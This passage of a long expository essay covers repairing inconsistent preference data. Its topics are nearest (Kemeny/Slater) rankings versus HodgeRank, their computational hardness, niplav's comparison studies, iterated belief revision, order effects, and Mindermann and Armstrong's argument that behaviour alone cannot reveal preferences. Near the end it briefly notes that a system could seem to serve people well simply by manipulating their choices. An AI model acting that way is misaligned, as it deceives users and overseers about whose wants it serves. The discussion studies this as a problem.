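The result is fragile. If the person had chosen C over A 12 times instead of 11, the margin for C over A would have been 4, and A-B-C would have tied with C-A-B.

### How the result differs from fitting scores

A nearest ranking never places an option directly below one that it beats. If it did, swapping the two would correct their order without affecting any other pair, which would give a closer ranking. The score-based order A-C-B is therefore not a nearest ranking, because it places C directly above B although the person chose B over C 12 times in 20.

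An option that beats every other must therefore come first in the nearest ranking, a property of the Kemeny rule that Jiang and colleagues also point out. In the earlier example, A narrowly beat both B and C, but B won every comparison with C. Both score methods put B first, but the nearest ranking is A-B-C, which contradicts 18 answers, compared with 20 for B-A-C.

When every pair comes up equally often, the two approaches can disagree only to a limited extent. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem that the option a Kemeny ranking places first always has a higher Borda count than the option it places last. Likewise, the Borda winner always ranks above the Borda loser in a Kemeny ranking. These guarantees don't cover the options in the middle, and B and C change places in the schedules example.

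The Kemeny ranking is more sensitive than least squares to how often the designer asks about each pair. If the person chooses C over A 55% of the time, the margin for that pair reaches 4 answers after 40 questions, and C-A-B is the nearest ranking from then on. Least squares didn't change its first choice until 70 questions. The Slater rankings don't change, since they depend only on which option won each pair. A designer can restore A-B-C by dividing each pair's margin by the number of questions asked about that pair.

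Finally, a ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. To train a reward model, a designer could give A, B and C the scores 3, 2 and 1, but nothing in the ranking supports making the two gaps equal.

### Why the nearest ranking is hard to find

Three options have 6 possible rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many for a designer to check one by one. Finding a Slater or Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of options. Such an algorithm would exist only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

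Madarasi proved that finding the smallest possible total distance from a ranking to three given rankings is NP-hard, even if the three split two to one on every pair. With two given rankings the problem is easy, because any ranking that respects the comparisons they share is nearest.

Peters independently proved the result for three rankings, using a reduction found by the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi shows that, unless P = NP, there is also no efficient way to check in general whether a proposed ranking is nearest. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) proves that even deciding whether a given option tops some Slater ranking is as hard as any problem solvable with one batch of questions to a machine that solves NP problems.

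The nearest ranking is easy to find when more than two thirds of the rankings agree on every pair. The majority verdicts then can't form a cycle, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a three-way cycle, so the majority order is the nearest ranking. Nearly consistent data are also manageable when every pair has a winner. The running time of the exact algorithm in *Faster FAST* grows exponentially only with how many options are badly out of place and how far out of place they are. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2010) starts from rankings whose total disagreement with the data is at most twice the minimum, and searches around them for the best one.

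Otherwise, the designer can settle for a ranking that contradicts close to the minimum number of answers. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) reports two efficient algorithms by van Zuylen and Williamson for combining complete rankings. One guarantees a ranking that contradicts at most 8/5 of the minimum, and the other at most 4/3. These guarantees are weak for someone who wavers a lot. If the schedule answers came from 20 rounds with changing rankings, the 8/5 guarantee allows 38.4 contradicted answers, more than the 36 that even the worst ranking, C-B-A, contradicts. The 4/3 guarantee allows 32, which rules out only two of the six rankings. The algorithms may do much better than their guarantees.

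Missing comparisons make the worst case far worse. Any ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of the comparisons. *Hardness of Approximation for Morse Matching* (2018) cites a theorem that implies no efficient algorithm can always find a ranking that fits more than 51% of the comparisons, even when some ranking fits 99%, if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture is a claim about how hard certain problems are to approximate. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of it in October 2026, along with a computer-checked version, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*, so the limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

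The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a direct proof that it is NP-hard to come within any fixed factor of the smallest number of options whose removal breaks every loop. The same is true of removing comparisons, because one can replace each option with two points joined by an arrow, and removing that arrow has the same effect as removing the option.

These results concern the hardest possible data, which real feedback may not resemble. They are still another reason for the designer to ask about every pair, because the 8/5 and 4/3 guarantees assume complete rankings.

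### How far the repair can be from the truth

If the person has a true ranking, the nearest ranking has at most twice as many errors as the verdicts it replaces, as mentioned earlier. To prove this, let T be the true ranking, D the stated verdicts, R the nearest ranking to them, and d the number of pairs on which two of these differ. Then

d(R, T) ≤ d(R, D) + d(D, T) ≤ 2 d(D, T)

The first step is the triangle inequality. If R and T disagree about a pair, D must disagree with one of them. The second step holds because R is at least as close to D as any other ranking, including T.

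No smaller factor would be correct, because the schedule data reach the limit when the true ranking is B-C-A, as shown earlier, or C-A-B. The table compares the errors for all six possible true rankings.

| True ranking | Errors in the verdicts | Errors in A-B-C | Errors in A-C-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C-A-B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B-C-A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A-C-B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B-A-C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
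| C-B-A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The bound is weaker for an approximate repair. If the repair reverses at most c times as many verdicts as necessary, the same argument shows that it has at most 1 + c times as many errors as the data. The score-based order A-C-B reverses two verdicts where one would do, so it can have up to three times as many errors as the data, and it has exactly that many when the truth is B-C-A. The argument also holds when counting answers instead of verdicts, so van Zuylen and Williamson's guarantees of 8/5 and 4/3 give factors of 2.6 and about 2.33.

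Each column of errors adds up to nine, so if all six rankings were equally likely to be true whatever the person had answered, neither repair would help on average. Repair helps only to the extent that the answers are evidence about the true ranking.

Suppose each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. Each additional answer that a ranking contradicts then makes that ranking 1.5 times less probable. A-B-C has a probability of about 59%, C-A-B 26% and A-C-B 12%. The expected number of pairs in the wrong order is 1.13 for the verdicts, 0.94 for A-C-B and 0.71 for A-B-C. Madarasi notes a similar link with the Mallows model, in which rankings are less probable the further they are from a central ranking. Under that model, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely centre.

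The choice between A-B-C and A-C-B depends partly on how people make mistakes. If they are equally likely to get any pair wrong, the nearest ranking is the best guess. If they make more mistakes when two options are close in value, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the best-fitting scores give A-C-B.

### niplav's comparison of the two methods

The pseudonymous researcher niplav compared nearest rankings with HodgeRank in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. The study covers every possible pattern of arrows between options, including gaps (no arrow) and indifference (an arrow each way).

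It gives two algorithms for the nearest ranking. EGEDmin goes through all the rankings, counts the arrows that one would have to add or remove to reach each one, and returns every ranking with the lowest count. Stepwise removes each minimum feedback arc set in turn and lists all the complete rankings that fit the remaining arrows. niplav proved that the two algorithms always return the same rankings. A ranking of n options has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, so if the person's graph has m arrows and the repair removes r of them, the total number of changes is

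n(n − 1)/2 − m + 2r

Only r depends on which ranking the designer chooses. A reader of *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav's first post on the method, suggested counting each removed arrow 1.5 times as much as each added one. This wouldn't change the result, because each extra removal requires exactly one extra addition. Another reader suggested using people's preferences about their own preferences, which could change the result by giving some arrows more weight than others.

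The third algorithm, HodgeResolve, gives every arrow a margin of 1, fits scores to those margins by least squares, and ranks the options by score, leaving equal scores tied. For the unweighted schedule cycle, EGEDmin returns three rankings, while HodgeResolve returns a three-way tie.

### How many repairs tie

niplav counted the nearest rankings for every graph with up to five options and for samples of larger graphs.

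| Options | Graphs examined | Average number of nearest rankings | Graphs with only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all 16 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 3 | all 512 | 2.63 | 28.1% |
| 4 | all 65,536 | 4.91 | 16.4% |
| 5 | all 33,554,432 | 9.43 | 9.9% |
| 6 | 90,927 | 18.14 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 1,580 | 36.41 | 3.6% |

The average number of nearest rankings roughly doubles with each added option, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit. The number of possible rankings grows faster, so the share that are nearest falls from 8% of 120 for five options to 0.7% of 5,040 for seven.

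Most of these ties come from missing preferences and indifference rather than cycles. In a random graph of this kind, half of all pairs have no strict preference, and a repair can often order such a pair either way without changing the ranking's distance from the person's preferences. If a person has compared nothing, every ranking ties. If people have to pick a winner in every pair, the average number of nearest rankings is only 1.5 for either three or four options.

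An example in earlier notes by niplav (2022) shows how gaps in a person's preferences can influence the repair. A person has seven options and only seven preferences: a over b, b over c, c over d, c over e, e over f, f over g, and g over b. Removing any one of the five preferences in the loop b, c, e, f, g restores consistency, and 49 rankings tie for nearest. Of these, 29 reverse "b over c", because removing that preference leaves the most freedom in ordering the other options. A designer who picked one of the 49 at random would overrule "b over c" more often than the other four preferences in the loop combined, although nothing suggests that the person cares less about it.

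### Whether consistent parts survive

Someone may have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. Ideally, a repair would leave the consistent parts alone. niplav looked at maximal consistent subsets, which are sets of options that the person ranks completely and without contradiction, and that would lose this property if any other option were added.

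| Options | Nearest ranking: average survival | Nearest ranking: all subsets survive | HodgeRank: average survival | HodgeRank: all subsets survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 94.4% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 80.1% | 93.2% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 79.4% | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 93.2% | 69.3% | 83.1% | 63.9% |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | 70.1% | 32.6% |

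The HodgeRank figures cover all graphs with up to five options and samples of 65,536 graphs for larger numbers of options. "Average survival" is the average share of a graph's subsets that survive. A subset that survives in only some of the tied rankings counts as the fraction of those rankings in which it survives.

The 80.1% for nearest rankings is probably wrong. The study prints it beside a count of 7,803,263 graphs, which is 23% of the total, and niplav's earlier notes show that this count came from a partial run of 10,499,314 graphs. The figure also breaks an otherwise smooth decline. A recount from the study's definitions gives about 88%, which would make the two methods roughly equal at five options.

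The comparison somewhat favors HodgeRank. Nearest rankings score 100% only if every ranking tied for nearest keeps all the subsets, whereas HodgeRank gets credit for a subset even if it leaves the options in it tied. With the schedule cycle, HodgeRank scores 100% by leaving every option tied, while the nearest rankings score two thirds because each verdict survives in two of the three. Nearest rankings still do better at six and seven options. niplav cautions that the samples are small, but if the 1,580 graphs were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points, less than half the gap at seven options.

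Both sets of figures also overstate how well repair would preserve people's consistent preferences. On average, half the options in the graphs have an arrow to themselves, and the published averages match a count that leaves those options out of every consistent subset. In the earlier notes, which left out such arrows, nearest rankings kept all consistent subsets in 88.1% of four-option graphs, not 94.4%. The lower figure is more relevant because nobody prefers an option to itself.

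### What the methods can and can't preserve

When several rankings tie for nearest, all of them can reverse the same preference. In niplav's example, a person prefers c to both a and b, prefers both of those to d, and prefers d to c. These preferences form two loops, and both include the preference for d over c. Reversing that one preference removes both loops, so both nearest rankings reverse it. HodgeRank reverses it too. By extending the example, niplav shows that nearest rankings can fail to preserve consistent subsets of any size.

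No practical method can avoid this entirely. Suppose a person has k separate cycles of three options, and prefers everything in the first cycle to everything in the second, and so on. A largest consistent subset contains one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3ᵏ of them. A ranking can keep at most two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it can keep at most 2ᵏ of these subsets. Keeping every subset in at least one ranking therefore takes at least (3/2)ᵏ rankings, which is 58 for 30 options and 3,326 for 60. niplav concludes that if a method always keeps every largest consistent subset in at least one of the rankings it outputs, its output and running time must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of options.

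| Property | Nearest ranking | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent rankings unchanged | yes | yes |
| Running time | NP-hard | grows with the cube of the number of options |
| Gives a single result | no | yes, if ties are allowed |
| Keeps every consistent subset | no | no |
| Keeps a better group above a worse one | yes | not always |

The last property applies when someone's preferences are inconsistent within each of two groups of options, but they prefer everything in one group to everything in the other. niplav proved that the nearest consistent rankings always place the whole preferred group above the other. If a ranking placed any worse-group option above a better-group one, then somewhere in it a worse-group option would sit directly above a better-group one, and swapping those two would bring the ranking closer to the person's stated preferences.

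niplav conjectured that HodgeRank keeps the groups apart as well, after checking all graphs with up to five options and random ones with up to 13. The conjecture is false. Suppose five top options each beat three middle options, the three middle options each beat a, and all nine of these options beat b. There are no other comparisons. Setting b's score to 0, least squares gives the top options 1.45, the middle ones 0.6, and a −0.05. HodgeRank therefore ranks b above a, although b lost to every other option. The chain of comparisons through the middle options and a puts b three steps below the top ones, but the direct comparisons put it only one step below them, and this pulls b's score up past a's.

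This can happen only when comparisons are missing. If the person picks a winner in every pair, HodgeRank orders options by their number of wins. Each option in the better group beats every option in the worse group, while an option in the worse group can beat only others in its own group. Every option in the better group therefore has more wins and ranks higher.

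## How the order of repairs changes the result

Least squares and the nearest ranking both work from totals, so they give the same result if the answers arrive in any order. But an assistant that adapts to its user may have to repair its stored preferences every time a new answer contradicts them, and each repair starts from the result of the previous one. Logicians call this iterated revision. It can be path dependent: the same answers can lead to different final rankings if they arrive in a different order.

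### Three verdicts in six orders

Suppose the designer receives the three majority verdicts about the schedules one at a time: A over B, then B over C, then C over A. The first two give the ranking A-B-C, which the third contradicts. The designer will reject C over A if the rule is to keep verdicts already accepted, but will drop A over B, the oldest, and end with B-C-A if the rule gives recent verdicts more weight.

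| Order of arrival | Keep earlier verdicts | Prefer recent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | A-B-C | B-C-A |
| B over C, A over B, C over A | A-B-C | C-A-B |
| A over B, C over A, B over C | C-A-B | B-C-A |
| C over A, A over B, B over C | C-A-B | A-B-C |
| B over C, C over A, A over B | B-C-A | C-A-B |
| C over A, B over C, A over B | B-C-A | A-B-C |

Each rule produces three different rankings, and each ranking comes from two of the six orders. The two rules never produce the same ranking from the same order, because one always drops the last verdict to arrive and the other always drops the first. The number of stated answers contradicted therefore depends on the order in which the verdicts happen to arrive, and ranges from 24 for A-B-C to 32 for B-C-A.

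The order of individual answers can also change the result. Suppose the 60 answers come in the 20 consistent rounds described earlier, in random order. A rule that always gives priority to recent answers ends with the ranking from the last round, regardless of the other 19, while one that always keeps earlier answers never moves from the ranking set in the first round. Under either rule, the result is A-B-C with probability 35%, C-A-B 30%, B-C-A 25% and A-C-B 10%. It contradicts 27 answers on average, three more than necessary.

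### What AGM leaves open

AGM uses a ranking, such as entrenchment, to decide which old beliefs to give up. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision* that AGM doesn't return a new ranking, so the next revision has none to use.

Two people can hold the same beliefs and still have reason to revise them differently. Suppose one worker says they prefer schedule A to B and then B to C, while another states the same preferences in the opposite order. Both now rank the schedules A-B-C. Both then come to prefer C to A, and each gives up the older of their two original comparisons. The first worker ends with B-C-A and the second with C-A-B. Their beliefs were identical before the last step, so no rule that considers only beliefs could produce both results.

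Under AGM, if q is consistent with the result of learning p, then learning p and then q has the same result as learning "p and q" together. So the order makes no difference if each is consistent with the result of learning the other, which is why A over B and B over C lead to A-B-C in either order. When new information conflicts with existing beliefs, AGM allows a wide range of responses. Friedman and Halpern discuss an extra postulate by Freund and Lehmann, under which the person then discards all their previous beliefs and starts again from the new information. For the schedules, this would leave only C over A.

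Most later theories revise a plausibility ordering instead of a set of beliefs. The believer ranks every possible situation by plausibility, possibly with ties, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. New information changes the ordering, and the next revision starts from the changed ordering. In the running example, the possible situations are the six rankings of the schedules, and a designer who knows nothing about the person starts with all six tied.

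### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for iterated revision. Booth and Meyer's *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) explains them roughly as follows, for someone who learns p and then q.

| Postulate | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | q implies p | the person ends with the same beliefs as if they had learned only q |
| C2 | q contradicts p | the person ends with the same beliefs as if they had learned only q |
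| C3 | learning only q would make the person believe p | they still believe p at the end |
| C4 | learning only q would not make the person reject p | they don't reject p at the end |

C1 and C2 mean that learning p doesn't change the relative plausibility of two situations if p is true in both or false in both. C3 and C4 mean that learning p never makes a situation in which p is false more plausible relative to one in which p is true.

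C2 has attracted the most criticism. One problem, which Freund and Lehmann noticed, is that it contradicts AGM if the postulates apply to belief sets. Suppose one person believes only that the alarm is on or the door is locked, and another believes only that the alarm is on or the door is unlocked. Both learn that the alarm is on, which implies both either-or statements, so they now have the same beliefs. Then both learn that the alarm is off after all. C2 requires the first person to conclude that the door is locked and the second that it is unlocked, as they would have if they had learned only that the alarm was off. But a rule that considers only their current beliefs has to treat them alike. Friedman and Halpern explain that the contradiction disappears if the postulates apply to plausibility orderings, because these can preserve the difference between the two people.

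*Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) discusses another objection, from Konieczny and Pino Pérez. Someone who knows nothing about a circuit learns that its adder and multiplier both work, and then that the multiplier is broken. They should presumably still believe that the adder works. But "the multiplier is broken" contradicts "the adder and the multiplier both work", so C2 requires them to believe only what they would have believed without the earlier information. The usual reply is that the person learned two things at once, not a single compound statement.

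Suppose a worker fills in a form ranking A first, B second and C third, and later says that C is better than B. If the designer stored the ranking as one statement, rule C2 cancels all of it, including A over B, which the worker never took back. If the designer stored it as separate comparisons, A over B can remain.

### Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision

The Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow many ways of revising an ordering. Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, define the three best-known ones:

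- Natural revision by p moves the most plausible situations in which p is true to the top and changes nothing else.
- Lexicographic revision moves every situation in which p is true above every situation in which it is false, and keeps the existing order within each group.
- Restrained revision makes the same move as natural revision, and also breaks any ties lower down in favour of p.

The table shows the result of applying them to the schedules, starting with all six rankings tied. It lists each ranking's plausibility level after A over B and then B over C have arrived, where level 1 is the most plausible.

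| Ranking | Verdicts it fits | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A-C-B | A over B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C-A-B | A over B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B-A-C | B over C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B-C-A | B over C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C-B-A | neither | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When C over A arrives, each method adopts the most plausible ranking that fits it. Lexicographic revision adopts B-C-A, which drops the oldest verdict, A over B. Natural and restrained revision adopt C-A-B, which drops the second verdict, B over C. Keeping both earlier verdicts would have given A-B-C, so the same order of arrival can produce any of the three rankings, depending on the method.

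Natural and restrained revision differ if the person takes back their first answer, for example by answering B over A instead of C over A. Restrained and lexicographic revision keep B over C, which is consistent with the new answer. Natural revision treats three rankings with B above A as equally plausible, and one of them places C above B, so it leaves the person with no preference between B and C. Darwiche and Pearl's best-known example has the same structure. Someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, then sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision, they stop believing that it is red.

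Booth and Meyer regard this as a fault, and exclude natural revision by requiring people to keep p if learning q alone would not have ruled it out. But lexicographic revision also has problem cases. Suppose a visitor to a wildlife park sees a red creature, and a local says that if it is red, it must be a bird. The creature then turns out not to be a bird. As with the schedule verdicts, any two of these three pieces of information are compatible, but all three together are not. Lexicographic revision drops the oldest, so the visitor stops believing that the creature is red, despite having seen it. Restrained revision drops the local's rule instead, and dropping the rule seems right.

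Restrained revision can also go wrong. Someone believes that either John or Mary, but not both, committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence first against John and then against Mary. Under restrained revision, the person concludes that Mary did it alone. Darwiche and Pearl think the person should conclude that both were involved, which is the result lexicographic revision gives.

None of the three methods is best for every case, because the right response depends on where the information came from. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (Liberatore, 2021) shows this by changing the story of the red bird. A friend tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and a postman says he saw something red there. The hunter finds no bird and concludes that both men were joking. The hunter should then stop believing that there was anything red, which is the result natural revision gives,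 although the three pieces of information are the same as before. Similarly, if a worker reverses an answer because they had been clicking at random, the designer should also doubt the other answers from that session, but if the worker only changed their mind about two schedules, the other answers should stand. A log of the comparisons isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

### Why accepting every new answer makes order matter

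Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision all satisfy AGM's Success postulate, so they always accept the newest input. When inputs conflict, the result of any such rule must depend on their order. If every order gave the same consistent result, that result would contain all the inputs, because any of them could come last. But a consistent result can't contain inputs that contradict one another. The same argument applies to any rule that always keeps the first input.

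The order of repairs might not matter if the answers were never wrong. Friedman and Halpern describe a setting in which people observe only what is true, so their observations can contradict their earlier beliefs but not one another. Someone who only rules out the situations that these observations exclude gets the same result in any order. The schedule answers don't fit this setting because they contradict one another as reports of a single fixed preference.

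Friedman and Halpern also consider a setting in which a new observation is weighed against existing beliefs. A scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones might drop two books from a tower, see them land together, and still want more experiments before giving up the belief. A designer could likewise require several answers for B over A before reversing a preference for A over B. Repeated answers would then have to add weight even when they confirm what the system already holds. Lexicographic revision doesn't allow this, because once it has accepted an answer, immediate repetitions of that answer change nothing, and a single later answer can overturn all of them.

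### What revision methods can reach

Postulates restrict individual revisions. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, asks instead which plausibility orderings a method can reach through any sequence of revisions. The paper defines nine abilities and determines which of them ten methods have. Five are especially relevant to preferences:

- A learnable method can reach any ordering from a state in which all situations are tied.
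- A damascan method can completely reverse any ordering.
- An equating method can make any two situations equally plausible.
- A dogmatic method can reach a state in which the person believes one thing and finds every alternative equally implausible.
- An amnesic method can return to the state in which everything is tied.

| Methods | Learnable | Damascan | Equating | Dogmatic | Amnesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
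| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Full meet, plain severe | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Radical | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The methods in the lower three rows can erase distinctions that the person made earlier. Full meet revision, for example, moves the most plausible situations that fit the new information to the top and ties all the others. After the person says they prefer A over B and B over C, it puts the ranking A-B-C first and ties the other five. If the person then says they prefer C over A, the method keeps only that preference.

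Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision have the opposite limitation, because they can separate tied situations but never tie them again. If all six rankings start out tied and the person says they prefer A to B, no later answers can make the system neutral between the two. If the person chooses A ten times and B ten times, the system will still end with a strict preference, even though the person may have none. More data of the same kind won't correct this drift from the person's hidden preference.

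In Liberatore's proof that these three methods can learn any ordering, the inputs describe the levels of the desired ordering, starting with the least plausible, and the methods rank each new input above the previous ones. If the same inputs arrive in the reverse order, the system learns the exact opposite ordering.

Forgetting everything is harder. Liberatore proves that no method can do this if it always accepts new information and leaves the ordering unchanged when the information is a tautology. Radical revision is amnesic, meaning it can forget everything, so it must break at least one of these conditions. None of the ten methods can turn every ordering into every other.

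### Taking several inputs at once

If a person gives several answers at the same time, the designer has no reason to process one before another. Parallel revision takes them together. Chandler and Booth propose a method with three steps:

1. Revise the original ordering by each input separately, which gives one new ordering per input.
2. Merge these orderings. In the simplest version, the top level of the merged ordering contains every situation that is at the top of any of them. The method then deletes those situations from all the orderings and repeats the step for the next level.
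3. Revise the merged ordering by all the inputs combined, so that the person accepts every one.

This gives the right result for the circuit. After learning that both parts work, the person considers "only the adder works" and "only the multiplier works" equally plausible, and both more plausible than "neither works". If they then learn that the multiplier is broken, they still believe the adder works. The method also lets the person drop that belief if they know the two parts always work or fail together. An earlier proposal by Delgrande and Jin would have them keep it even then.

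Suppose a schedule has the verdicts A over B and B over C arrive together, and C over A arrive later. After the merging and the final revision, A-B-C ranks first, C-B-A ranks last, and the other four rankings are tied in between. Adding C over A then leaves C-A-B and B-C-A tied for first. The system keeps C over A but leaves B's position undecided, because there is no reason to trust one of the earlier verdicts more than the other.

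Parallel revision doesn't help if all three verdicts arrive at once, because it guarantees a consistent result only when the inputs are consistent with one another. Its last step requires the person to accept all three verdicts, but no ranking fits them all. The designer would have to repair the verdicts before using them.

### Decisions on linked propositions

The order of decisions can change the result even when the person doesn't change their mind or learn anything new. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2004) studies people who consider a series of linked propositions one at a time. For each proposition, the person has an initial disposition, the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. If the propositions they have already accepted imply the new one or its negation, they accept what is implied. Otherwise, they follow their disposition.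 List calls this rule priority to the past.

In one of List's examples, a person is inclined to accept all of the following:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to decide, compulsory national service isn't justifiable.
- National service reduces crime by young people.
- If it reduces crime, it is justifiable.
- National service is justifiable.

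The person concludes that national service isn't justifiable if they begin with the two statements about freedom, and that it is justifiable if they begin with the two about crime. Each step is logically valid in both cases.

List proves that two orders can lead to opposite conclusions about a proposition if and only if one consistent set of propositions the person is inclined to accept implies it and another implies its negation. If we treat transitivity as fixed, this is true of every verdict in the schedule cycle, because the other two verdicts imply its reverse. Whoever chooses the order of the questions can therefore get either answer about any one pair.

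Order can matter even when the preferences don't contradict each other. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no view on how A compares with C. If the question about A and C comes last, they accept A over C because it follows from their other answers. If it comes first, they leave it open, and List's procedure doesn't return to it. The designer can prevent this by working out the consequences again at the end, though that wouldn't resolve a cycle.

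*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the model to explain framing effects. Different descriptions of a problem can lead someone to consider the background questions in a different order and so reach a different decision.

Groups face a harder problem because of Condorcet's paradox and others like it. List describes a government of three people considering proposals to spend more on education, health care and defence. A different pair of members supports each proposal. All three members oppose a tax increase but agree that approving all three proposals would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the increase and later have to turn down one of the spending proposals. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all the spending and then have to raise taxes.

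According to another of List's theorems, no way of combining individual views avoids path dependence in general if it gives everyone equal weight, allows any consistent set of views and always decides every proposition. A designer who pools answers from many people and repairs them one by one can therefore get a result that depends on the order of repairs, even if nobody has contradicted themselves.

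Path dependence also makes manipulation possible. Someone who controls the agenda can choose the order that leads to their preferred result. Even when the order is fixed, members may have a reason to vote against their own views. If taxes come last, a member who supports more spending on health care but cares most about taxes can vote against the health proposal. The government then approves only two proposals and doesn't need to raise taxes.

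### Removing the effect of order

The most direct remedy is to process all the data together. Least squares and the nearest ranking need only the number of answers on each side of each pair, so for three schedules the designer stores only six numbers, however many answers arrive. Storing these counts is much better than storing only the current ranking, which loses the verdicts that earlier repairs rejected. The counts can also take less space than a full plausibility ordering, which has to cover every possible ranking. Liberatore's 2021 paper gives an algorithm that avoids storing the full ordering by working directly from the sequence of revisions. But a designer who has kept the whole sequence could also process it all at once.

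Pooling counts old answers as much as new ones. Suppose the 15 answers for A over B came first, and the 5 for B over A came after the worker had a child. Pooling still puts A above B, although the worker now wants B. Giving recent answers more weight would help, but then order affects the result again, and the designer has to decide how quickly answers should lose their weight. Computing the nearest ranking after each new answer can also be slow when there are many options.

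Merging treats the verdicts symmetrically without pooling the raw answers, but it may preserve very little information. If the designer revises separately by each of the three schedule verdicts and then merges the orderings by Chandler and Booth's second step, all six rankings tie, because each is at the top of at least one ordering. Counting how many verdicts each ranking fits preserves more information, but this is equivalent to finding the Slater rankings, and three rankings tie.

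List notes that a decision path can order propositions by how much weight each deserves, rather than by time. The designer could therefore accept verdicts in order of their margins, starting with the widest. Keeping earlier verdicts then gives A-B-C, whatever order the answers arrived in. This is quick to compute, but as with any ranking based on answer counts, a wide margin need not mean an important preference. Equal margins also still leave the order undecided.

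A designer who doesn't want to choose an order can report every result that some order produces. Under the rule that keeps earlier verdicts, these results correspond exactly to the maximal consistent subsets discussed earlier. If the verdicts in such a subset are processed first, the rule keeps them all, and the set it ends with is always maximal. For the three schedule verdicts, the designer would report A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed averaging over the orders, which here would give all three schedules the same average position.

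A report listing every ranking the repairs could produce can be too long to use. In niplav's example of separate three-option cycles, ten cycles would produce 59,049 rankings. The report can also be uninformative. If the designer applies the rule to the 60 individual answers instead of the three verdicts, each of the six possible rankings results from some order of repairs, so the report rules none of them out.

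The report is more useful when its rankings agree on something. If the person had also compared the three schedules with a fourth, D, and preferred all three to D, every ranking would put D last. The designer could then rule out D and ask the person only about A, B and C.

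## Telling a mistake from a real preference

If the person with the schedules chose C over A by mistake, overruling that choice corrects an error. If they chose C because it leaves time for a sick parent, overruling it takes away something they care about. The answers split 11 to 9 in both cases, so the designer needs some other way to tell a mistake from a preference.

### Why behaviour isn't enough

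In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Mindermann and Armstrong ask what an observer can learn about someone's wants without assuming that the person is rational. They explain behaviour with two components. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner p is the way the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and blind spot. Together they produce the policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

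p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and trying to find them. More observation doesn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. The table applies this to the three schedule verdicts.

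| What the person wants | How they choose | Effect of overruling "C over A" |
|---|---|---|
| A most, then B, then C | correctly, except for a slip between C and A | corrects the error |
| B most, then C, then A | correctly, except for a slip between A and B | adds a second error |
| exactly what they chose in each pair, because the alternative matters to them | correctly every time | removes a real preference |
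| nothing in particular | from habit | changes nothing they care about |
| the opposite of what they chose in each pair | always the worse option | gives them what they want, by luck |

Mindermann and Armstrong call explanations like those in the last three rows degenerate. These explanations predict the person's choices just as well as the other two, even though they may sound absurd.

An assistant that guesses wrong can lose a lot of reward. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best it could have done. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem that, whatever the assistant does, some possible reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum. Suppose an assistant must pick one of two schedules, each worth between −1 and 1. If one is worth 1 and the other −1, flipping a coin loses 1 on average, which is half the maximum of 2. Always picking the same schedule could lose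 the full 2.

The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to detect. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, their preferences may have changed, or they may have the same preferences as before and have chosen badly. Both explanations fit the purchase. A system that assumes people always choose rationally will conclude that they want the product, so it could appear to serve people well just by changing their choices.

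### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, written K. They then show that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest:

1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour contains everything needed to generate the policy, since one only has to apply p to R. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the explanation.
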